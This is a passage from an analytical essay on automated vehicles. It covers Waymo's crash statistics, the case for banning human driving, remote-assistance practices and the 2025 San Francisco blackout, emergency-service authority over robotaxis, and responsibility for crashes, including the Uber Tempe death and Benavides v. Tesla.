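The first row depends on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the benchmark rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 per cent. The estimate for all injuries is more precise, at roughly 79 to 85 per cent. It relies partly on an adjustment for the 32 per cent of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, without which the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) had earlier made this kind of comparison over 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*.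 Waymo publishes the files that others need to check its results.

Sparrow and Howard's argument depends on the danger to third parties, and Waymo's cars also did well on this measure, with 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. On the streets where they operate, these cars are therefore safer for other people than the average driver is.

It is less clear how much safer Waymo is than a good driver. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars. Waymo can't compare itself with sober, attentive drivers in the same way, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied 25 million miles of Waymo's driving and found 90 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers of recent models, so newer cars do not explain the result. Emergency braking seems unlikely to let human drivers match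 Waymo's record. Waymo estimates that it prevents half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Those are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent perhaps one crash in eight.

The data also leave out much of what a national ban would cover. They exclude motorways, come from five American urban areas with no appreciable snow, and describe one company's cars, which can ask staff for help. The cars have driven too few miles for a separate result on deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of little more than one per 100 million miles, so average human driving over the same distance would lead to only about three deaths. These figures might support restricting human driving in central Phoenix, but a government can learn very little from them about mountain roads in winter.

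### Freedom to drive

Banning human driving requires a stronger argument than allowing automated vehicles. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* proposes that people have a duty to use a technology only if it greatly reduces a serious risk they impose on others, no considerably better and fairer alternative exists, and using it is not too burdensome. The essay finds the duty most plausible for drivers who are much more dangerous than average, such as those who are drunk or have certain medical conditions.

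It also warns that people become less able to make decisions if machines make too many for them. That seems exaggerated if machines take over only the driving, since people who travel by train still run their own lives. A more persuasive objection is that a ban would end an activity some people love because of a risk that is small on any one trip. At Waymo's benchmark rate, somebody who drives 1,000 miles a year for pleasure has about a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of being in a crash that seriously injures or kills someone. But ten million such drivers would be in about 2,000 of these crashes a year.

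The answer depends partly on whether one judges a single driver's choice or the policy that permits all such choices. A government could reduce the total danger without banning human driving entirely, for example by keeping some quiet roads open to human drivers, requiring a harder test, or banning manual driving only in crowded city centres. Sparrow and Howard's own reasoning seems to allow this if the remaining danger is low enough.

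Public opinion is another obstacle. In a City, University of London survey that the North Dakota essay cites, only 18 per cent of respondents were comfortable with automated cars that were as safe as the average driver. Most wanted them to be much safer than the safest human, or never to cause a serious collision. If people want that much safety before they share the road with automated cars, they are unlikely to accept less before they are made to give up driving.

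### Sharing the road with human drivers

Sparrow and Howard regard mixed traffic as a reason to ban human driving sooner. A driverless car can predict other driverless cars more easily than it can predict human drivers, and people may learn to cut in front of a car that always gives way. They also mention early trials in which human drivers had difficulty because driverless cars stopped unexpectedly.

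Waymo's record suggests that mixed traffic is a smaller problem than was feared in 2017, because Waymo achieved all of its improvement on roads full of human drivers. But the problem remains. Injury crashes in which one vehicle hit the back of another fell by only 48 per cent and now account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals do not show which vehicle ran into which. Removing human drivers might prevent many of these crashes, but this is still a prediction, because nobody has measured crashes in a city without human drivers.

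A ban could not end human driving quickly, because the average car was about ten years old in the European Union and eleven in the United States when Sparrow and Howard wrote. They therefore expect laws that forbid manual controls in new cars, or that forbid people to drive a car that could drive itself. The second rule would have the unfortunate side effect of letting keen drivers keep their right to drive by holding on to an older, less safe car.

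### Who could still get around

On the other hand, letting people keep their old cars would protect those who can't afford a new one. An immediate ban would do the most harm to them and to people living where driverless taxis don't operate. A farm worker, for example, could lose the only way of getting to work.

Sparrow and Howard expect sharing driverless cars to cost far less than owning one, and they imagine minibuses that take people from home to the railway station. However, this depends on somebody paying for the service in places where it makes no profit. A government that wanted to ban human driving fairly would first have to provide the replacement at a price current drivers could afford.

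In the later stages they describe, cars would bid against each other in an electronic auction for the right to cross a junction. If the bids were in money, richer passengers could pay to cross first while others waited.

### Depending on a few companies

A country that banned human driving would rely on whoever supplied its automated vehicles. If there were only two or three suppliers, passengers would have little protection against higher prices or the withdrawal of an unprofitable service. They would also be exposed to faults that affect every car at once, because Sparrow and Howard observe that all cars running the same software effectively have the same driver.

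If a regulator took the faulty fleet off the road, people would need another way to travel. Today they could drive themselves, but twenty years after a ban on human driving, many of them would never have learned, and few cars would have a steering wheel. Sparrow and Howard also expect cities to replace traffic lights, speed limit signs and street signs with digital versions that only cars can read, once no human needs the physical ones. Repealing the ban would then do almost nothing to help people drive again.

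The subordination principle is meant to prevent this kind of irreversible dependence, but the risk is an argument against certain kinds of ban more than against bans in general. A city could keep its signs, require several competing operators and maintain a bus service with trained drivers. These measures would cost money every year, and the longer the driverless cars worked well, the harder it would be to persuade voters to keep paying.

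## Whose orders must a driverless car follow?

The subordination principle puts machines under human authority but does not specify which humans hold it. A driverless taxi carries a passenger, belongs to a company, runs under a state permit and shares the street with strangers. These parties can want different things from it at once, for example when a passenger's route home uses a street that firefighters need to clear.

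### Passengers and owners

Passengers choose the destination but have very little say over the driving. Waymo's cars keep to posted speed limits, so a late passenger cannot order one to go faster. In Tesla's taxis, passengers can also call a remote employee, who can change the destination or unlock the doors.

A passenger with a badly bleeding arm has a good reason to ask a driverless car to speed to hospital. A police officer might forgive a human driver for doing so, but the car can't easily check the injury, and anyone in a hurry could claim to have one. Refusing all such requests seems the better rule, provided the passenger can quickly reach a person who can send for an ambulance.

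Most driverless cars belong to the company that runs them, so owner and operator rarely disagree. That will change when individuals own Tesla Cybercabs. Even then, the owners will depend on Tesla for the car's software.

### How remote assistance works

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies how people help their vehicles from a distance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, answered for Aurora, which makes driverless trucks. Markey's office published that letter with replies from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The details differ, but remote assistance usually works like this:

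1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. A Motional car stops and sends a request along with its own proposed plan. A Waymo may ask even when it could confidently proceed, and it keeps making its own decisions while it waits.
2. Software assigns the request to a free assistant. At Waymo, that person must have passed a test for that type of request.
3. The assistant examines the scene through the car's cameras and other sensors. Zoox's staff can also see what the car intends to do.
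4. The assistant answers a question, approves the car's plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area.
5. The car checks the suggestion against what it detects at that moment, then follows, delays or refuses it.

At Waymo the exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to a pool to wait for another car's request. If nobody answers, the vehicle should make itself safe. An Aurora truck, for instance, would pull off the motorway.

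Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the arrangement to phoning a friend. The comparison fits because the car initiates the call, which matters for human authority. Waymo's assistants do not watch its cars, so they will not notice when a car makes a mistake without requesting help. They advise the car, but are much less able to override it than Germany's technical supervisors, who can deactivate a vehicle at any time.

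Two companies also allow limited direct control. As a last resort, Tesla's staff may take over a car that is stopped or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road. As of February, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. But his office's report on the inquiry, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

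The two cases are compatible. A car can check for itself whether a path is clear, but if it asked a person for help because it couldn't tell which rule applied, it has little basis for checking the answer. Its power to refuse therefore protects better against collisions than against a person misreading the scene.

Waymo says its remote assistants give advice and do not drive. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, disagrees in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that a single input can be enough to make somebody a driver, and that a Waymo asking for help might count as a Level 2 car for a few tens of seconds. Level 2 seems a poor fit, because the assistant has not been watching the road and cannot brake. Still, an assistant whose approval sends a waiting car across a junction has made a driving decision, even if Waymo calls it advice.

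### What the Senate inquiry found

At a Senate commerce committee hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed that some of the company's assistants work in the Philippines. Markey's inquiry found that none of the other six companies used assistants abroad. It also compared the companies' delays in sending information between car and assistant.

| Company | Where assistants work | US driving licence | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
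|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Required | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Required | 100–140 (500 at worst) |
| Motional | Nevada | Required, with exceptions for disability | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | Required | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Required | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Not for staff in the Philippines, who need a local one | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
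| Zoox | United States | Required | 333 at worst |

Markey's office treated the differences in delay as a serious risk, citing research that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but conceded that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second probably matters little when the assistant needs several seconds to look at the scene and reply, and when the car does its own emergency braking. Licences seem more important, since cars send assistants requests about situations where local traffic rules matter. Waymo trains its overseas staff in those rules and reserves the most complex incidents for a team in the United States.

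All seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene, which is the most useful number. Waymo argued that a raw count of requests would reveal little about its system because the car resolves most of them before anybody answers. Publishing the number of answered requests as well would address that concern, so it is a weak reason to publish neither number.

Waymo also told Markey that its ratio of assistants to vehicles was confidential. But in the same letter it said that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and over 3,000 cars in its fleet, which is one assistant for roughly 43 cars if every car is on the road. In March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance.

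### The San Francisco power cut

One person can assist many cars only if the cars need help at different times. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymos came to dark traffic lights the same afternoon.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But as a precaution from its early days, a car sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it should cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in that they backed up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

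*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with a state regulator, gives the fullest account of what followed. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymos operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The car eventually drove on after 96 per cent of these stops, which leaves about 64 after which someone may have had to fetch it. The figure of 1,500 stalled cars in some accounts apparently counts stops rather than vehicles.

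Three of the stops directly hindered emergency crews.

- **2:20 p.m.:** The first firefighters reached the burning substation and found a Waymo blocking traffic. They had to move it to let other crews in.
- **5:14 p.m.:** An ambulance set out for an address near Seventh Street and met a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff rang the company's emergency hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
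- **5:32 p.m.:** Crews set out for another fire, and the city sent the first of two messages telling companies to avoid the area. A Waymo blocked one of the crews anyway. A dispatcher asked the company to remove it at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. Over about five hours that day, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent most of the time on hold, including much of one 53-minute call. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly.

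San Francisco recorded 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city's figures are incomplete because its staff were busy with the emergency, and the figures do not fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. But the hotline calls alone show that people entitled to give orders could not get them through.

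Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. Simple arithmetic supports his view. Twenty assistants who each handle two requests a minute can keep up with 40 requests a minute. If 50 arrive every minute, 600 cars are waiting after an hour, and the newest request will take 15 minutes to reach a person. A company that staffs for the average day will fall behind like this whenever one event triggers requests from the whole fleet.

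Sorting the queue of requests better might also help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant may have had to free one car before another could move, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Smith also suggested that the cars might have rejected assistants' advice, though he had no evidence of this. He argues that a system that simply pauses in a live lane while it waits for a person may be better described as Level 3 than Level 4.

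Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It has thus responded to the shortage of human help partly by reducing how often its cars request it. This is probably the right choice for routine crossings, because confirming a crossing that a car could usually handle alone can take an assistant away from another car that is blocking an ambulance.

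Supervisors, the city's elected legislators, questioned Waymo at a hearing in March. The company apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that Waymo would not commit to connecting the city's warnings to its software.

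### Police and fire crews

A firefighter in San Francisco who finds a driverless car in the way first tries to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, the firefighter talks to the company through a microphone and speaker on the outside of the car. The company may move the car remotely or, if it can't, release the controls so that the firefighter can drive it away. So when hand signals fail, the firefighter needs help from someone far away to move the car. The day before the March hearing, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

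California had already decided to strengthen the emergency services' position through a 2024 law, *CA AB1777*, which led to new rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

- Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.
- Each vehicle must have a two-way voice link, so that officials nearby can talk to a remote operator.
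- An emergency official can send a geofencing message, which marks out an area electronically. Within two minutes, the company must direct its vehicles to leave the area or keep out of it.

The official also decides how long the restriction lasts. While in force, it overrides a passenger's destination and the company's choice of route. The official commands the company, which then commands the cars. The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction, so a car stuck behind a fire engine may receive the instruction in time and still be there ten minutes later. It is also uncertain how well the rule suits privately owned cars, because the DMV describes a manufacturer directing "its fleet".

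The same regulations let police cite companies for traffic violations through notices of noncompliance, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

The first months have been discouraging, although there is little evidence about the 30-second and two-minute limits. Three days after the provisions took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. The city had planned a geofence, but robotaxis still stalled in traffic lanes and some reportedly ran out of battery. Ordering vehicles to leave does not help once the roads are full, and CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic and that some removals took three to four hours.

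For Fleet Week in October, robotaxis had to stay out of much of the waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. for three days, while human-driven taxis could still enter. Avoiding an area closed in advance is much easier for a driverless car than getting out of a crowd.

California has also passed SB 1246, which takes effect in July 2028. The law will fine robotaxi companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). It will also require remote staff to work in the United States and hold licences, which would end Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines for its cars in California.

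### Cities and state regulators

The state holds most of the power over robotaxis in California. San Francisco's mayor had to ask state officials to make companies share live data and prove that their cars can cope with large events. Trevellyan (2026) reports in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* that the council asked for more local control in September. Smith says local officials are often among the best informed people in this field and the least empowered. A state has reasons to avoid different rules in every town, but those reasons are weaker when the decision is whether to close a street on the night of a fire.

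A state regulator can restrict a whole fleet at once, which no passenger or firefighter can do. On 17 November 2026, the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)). The order did not depend on a car understanding a hand signal or a passenger noticing a fault, but a regulator acts only after it learns of a problem.

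### When people abuse a car's obedience

Pedestrians have no official authority over a driverless car, but they can stop one by standing in front of it. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning, analysed this power with game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). When a pedestrian and a driver meet at a crossing, each wants the other to wait, but both do badly if neither waits. Pedestrians usually wait where they doubt the driver will stop. An automated car will reliably stop, so they no longer have that reason to wait.

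Suppose a pedestrian values avoiding a wait at 1 unit and avoiding being hit at 10,000. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 10,000. The pedestrian would wait if human drivers fail to stop 1 time in 100, but would step out in front of an automated car that fails 1 time in a million.

Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians could cross with impunity. City centres might become better places to walk, but passengers might avoid automated cars because they would be slow. Only the second result looks like a problem of abuse, and even there it is hard to fault a pedestrian for crossing where the car ought to yield. The model applies less well in mixed traffic, where the next car may have a distracted human driver.

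Deliberate obstruction is a different case. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. In 2024 two men there stood in front of a Waymo and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. A human driver might have reversed away or edged forward. No acceptable rule would let the car run the men over, but the car could keep its doors locked, back away if there is room and connect the passenger to somebody who can call the police.

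A system that can command a whole fleet is a larger target for attackers. Senator Markey warned the companies that hostile actors might seize an overseas assistance centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). The companies replied that they encrypt their communications and verify their staff's identity. Most also said that their remote assistants cannot steer and that the car would reject an unsafe path.

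That reply is fairly persuasive about attackers making cars crash, but much less so about attackers making them stop. An attacker who could imitate a geofencing message or an instruction to pull over would be asking each car to do something that appears perfectly safe. In San Francisco, hundreds of stationary cars have already obstructed ambulances.

### What an order of authority would have to settle

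The people who claim a say over a driverless car have authority over different things, so ranking them would not be enough. A firefighter should be able to clear a street but should not choose where the passenger goes next. A regulator can close the freeways to a fleet, but can't judge whether one car should reverse to let a stretcher past.

Any workable order would also have to define "stop". A car that stops across a fire station's exit is more dangerous than one that keeps moving, even though people tend to regard stopping as the safe command that anyone may give. Emergency crews often need a different command, one that makes the car get out of the way.

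It seems sensible to require more proof of identity for orders with wider effects. A car might back up ten metres for anyone who appears to be directing traffic, since an impostor would gain little from it. But an order to empty a district should come only through a secure channel, from an official the company can identify.

There should also be limits on when the car can refuse an order. It should refuse to drive into a person, whoever gives the order. But it should follow a firefighter's order to cross a solid line or mount an empty kerb, because the firefighter can probably judge the scene better than the car or an assistant watching through its cameras.

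The hardest case is a disaster in which the mobile network fails. The geofencing message may not arrive, the assistant can't see the car, and the company can't release the controls. Someone on the street would then need a way to move the car without anyone else's permission, such as a physical key held by fire crews. A thief could steal such a key, but without one, the people nearest the emergency would have no authority over the car.

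## Who is responsible when an automated car does harm?

An automated car will sometimes injure somebody, however carefully people settle who may command it. The British principles of robotics treat humans as the responsible agents, so some human has to answer for the injury. Two philosophers have argued that when the machine learns its own behaviour, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible.

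### The responsibility gap

Somebody who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) attributes this difference to control. Users learn from an operating manual, even an unwritten one, what a product will do, and so control of it passes from the maker to them. Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn.

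1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict everything it will do.
3. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its actions to be responsible for them.
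4. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

The most car-like of Matthias's examples is a robot dog. It learns that galloping saves its battery, starts to gallop around the flat and injures a child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents instructed it to gallop. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so a mistake is not necessarily a sign of bad workmanship.

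Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons by ruling out everyone who might be responsible. His example is a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer of the risk, or if the weapon's choices come more from its experience than from their work. The commanding officer is not responsible if the weapon really chose its own target. The weapon can't be responsible either, because it would have to be able to suffer to be punished. Sparrow holds that armies may not use a weapon if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

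That conclusion does not apply directly to roads, because it relies on a rule about war, in which people kill deliberately. Most traffic deaths are accidents, and people already accept that some are nobody's fault, for example when a driver has a first heart attack at the wheel. Sparrow evidently does not think the gap rules out driverless cars, since ten years later he and Mark Howard argued for banning human drivers.

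### A crash that nobody foresaw

Suppose a robotaxi's software has learned from millions of recorded encounters that people standing beside a delivery van with flashing hazard lights almost never step into the road. Most of the people recorded were couriers sorting parcels. No engineer wrote this rule, and none could find it by reading the network's numerical weights. The car passed all its tests. One morning a customer collects a parcel from a van and steps into the road, and the car hits her without slowing down.

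The passenger chose only the destination, and no engineer chose the rule, so Matthias's argument seems to apply. But the company knew that training produces some wrong rules, even if it did not know about this one. If it expected one death per 200 million miles and planned to drive a billion miles a year, it could predict about five deaths a year, though not who would die or why. It had full control over whether to run the service, and it chose to run it.

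Matthias anticipates this reply and objects that a statistic can't rule out errors, and so doesn't help to assign responsibility. This seems too strict. A quarry owner who blasts rock knows that stones will occasionally fly over the fence, and nobody excuses the owner because each stone's path was unpredictable.

However, the statistic does not show that the company did anything wrong. If its cars were much safer than human drivers and it had tested them thoroughly, running the service may have been the right decision. The company would then be responsible for the risk it took, but perhaps nobody would be to blame for this woman's death. This responsibility gap is much narrower than the one Matthias describes.

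The responsibility gap may also be short-lived. After the crash, the company can test how its cars behave around delivery vans, and if it leaves the rule in place, nobody could call a second death unforeseen. Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that each keep learning on their own after release. If a fleet's behaviour changes only through software updates, the company can test each update before releasing it.

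### Users, supervisors and existing law

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) accept that the car's users may have a duty to watch the road and intervene. This duty would apply only while users have a real chance of preventing a crash, because blaming somebody for a death they could not have stopped would be a kind of defamation.

For a car whose user can't intervene, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider making users pay without blaming them. They think it would be unfair to charge only the person whose car happened to crash, since everyone else who used such a car took the same risk. They would have all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. Suppose a million people each travel 1,000 miles a year in robotaxis, five deaths result, and compensation is $10 million per death. If all the users share the cost, each pays $50.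 If only those whose cars crashed pay, five people owe $10 million each and the rest owe nothing.

This is a fair way to raise the money, but it gives the manufacturer less reason to make the cars safer. Insurers could restore some of that incentive by charging more to insure less safe cars, or by recovering money from the makers of defective ones. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also ask whether the law should reduce manufacturers' liability so that it does not hold back a technology that could save lives. That worry looks less pressing now that Waymo runs thousands of driverless cars without such protection.

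The philosopher Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), accepts that an automated car is a limited kind of agent, because it pursues goals and adjusts to its surroundings. But he argues that it acts under the supervision and authority of people, who are responsible for it somewhat as a superior is responsible for a subordinate. To identify who is responsible, he suggests asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows and who broadly understands how it works.

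In the delivery van case, the answer to all of these questions is the company or people who work for it. With driver assistance, the driver supervises the car and can stop it, but the manufacturer understands it and decided how it steers. Asking Nyholm's questions shows that both are involved, but not how much of the responsibility each should bear.

De Cock Buning and de Bruin (2017) argue in *Autonomous intelligent cars* that the law and technology of the time showed that the second British principle, which makes humans the responsible agents, was already "future proof" for autonomous cars. Later legislation partly supports them. The British Act, for instance, makes an authorised company, rather than the car itself, responsible for how a vehicle drives.

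The principle that humans are responsible for the harm automated cars do lasts partly because it leaves so much open. It does not specify which humans are responsible, so it would allow a law that made passengers pay for every crash or one that sent the most junior employee to prison. Matthias and Sparrow doubt that anyone can *fairly* be held responsible, and pointing out that somebody is always legally responsible does not answer them.

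### The moral crumple zone

When a complicated system fails, people may be too quick to blame somebody. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Joichi Ito used the term for drivers held responsible on roads too boring to keep their attention.

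An automated car could create a responsibility gap, where there is nobody to blame for a harm, or a moral crumple zone, where people blame the wrong person or blame one person too much. A moral crumple zone seems more likely when somebody is sitting in the driver's seat, because the public, the police and the courts are used to blaming drivers.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was using the car to test its automated driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before it.

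| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down, and keeps looking down for about five seconds |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent, but suppresses braking for a second |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gently |
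| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings, although the company trained its operators to watch for them. The one-second pause was meant to prevent needless braking after false alarms. During the pause, the system relied on the operator to act but did not alert her.

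Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during tests, partly because its radar might have interfered with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat.

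Uber had good reason to expect this kind of lapse. In the previous year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, dismissing nine and retraining the rest. Even so, about five months before the crash, it cut each car's crew from two people to one. It rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing the operator, and it had no safety division. Vasquez had already completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

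The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign blame, but this ranking puts the person supervising the car first. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that the NTSB correctly described how routine wears down a supervisor's vigilance and then inexplicably named the supervisor as the cause.

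The criminal process was more one-sided than the NTSB's investigation. Polk (2019), a prosecutor from a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road.

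Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported. After the NTSB released its documents, the company said it regretted the crash, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, each car carried two operators and drove no faster than 25 mph. Uber kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and had changed its own software to account for people crossing the road anywhere.

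Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had more control than the term implies, since she could see the road, could brake and knew the rule about phones. Playing a television show during a shift is also worse than the lapses in attention that affect almost anyone supervising a reliable machine. But she was the only person prosecutors charged, although she had the least say over how the test was run. The managers who cut the crew and the engineers who left the car without working emergency brakes could also have prevented the death, and they share responsibility with her.

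The Tempe crash is also a poor example of a responsibility gap. Pedestrians crossing between junctions and bored operators using phones are easy to foresee, and Uber had foreseen both in its training and rules.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil court can divide responsibility for a crash, which a criminal charge against one person cannot do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). His car hit an SUV parked on the hard shoulder with two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

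Tesla maintained that McGee alone was at fault because he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee about two-thirds responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages.

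The two sides disagree about how much of this Tesla would owe even if the verdict stands. Before the trial, they agreed to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Michigan Public (2025) explains that Tesla counts only its own share, about $43 million, which would cap the punitive damages at $129 million and the total at $172 million. The plaintiffs count all $129 million of compensation, including McGee's share, so the cap would be $387 million and would not reduce the punitive award.

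Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, objects to a legal duty to fit safety features that are not yet industry standard. This objection has some merit because a jury judging with hindsight can always imagine a safer car. But if the law required only standard features, no manufacturer would have to improve its driver monitoring until its rivals had.

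Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver, McGee, mainly responsible. That conclusion does not follow from the jury's finding, because McGee may deserve most of the blame for this crash while Tesla deserves punishment for an earlier decision that affected every owner of the car. The foundation also argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible at all, which would be a better reason to reverse the award if the evidence supported it.

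McGee took two-thirds of the responsibility, but for things he controlled, and Tesla was still held partly at fault, so he does not seem to have been a moral crumple zone. If the verdict survives, makers of driver assistance will find it harder to argue that a driver's carelessness is a complete defence. In a crash with no driver, a jury could divide fault only among companies, their suppliers and the other people on the road.

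### Paying, correcting and being to blame

After a crash, "who is responsible?" may mean who should pay for the harm, who should prevent another crash, or who did wrong. These can be different people, and someone can be responsible in the first two senses without having been at fault.

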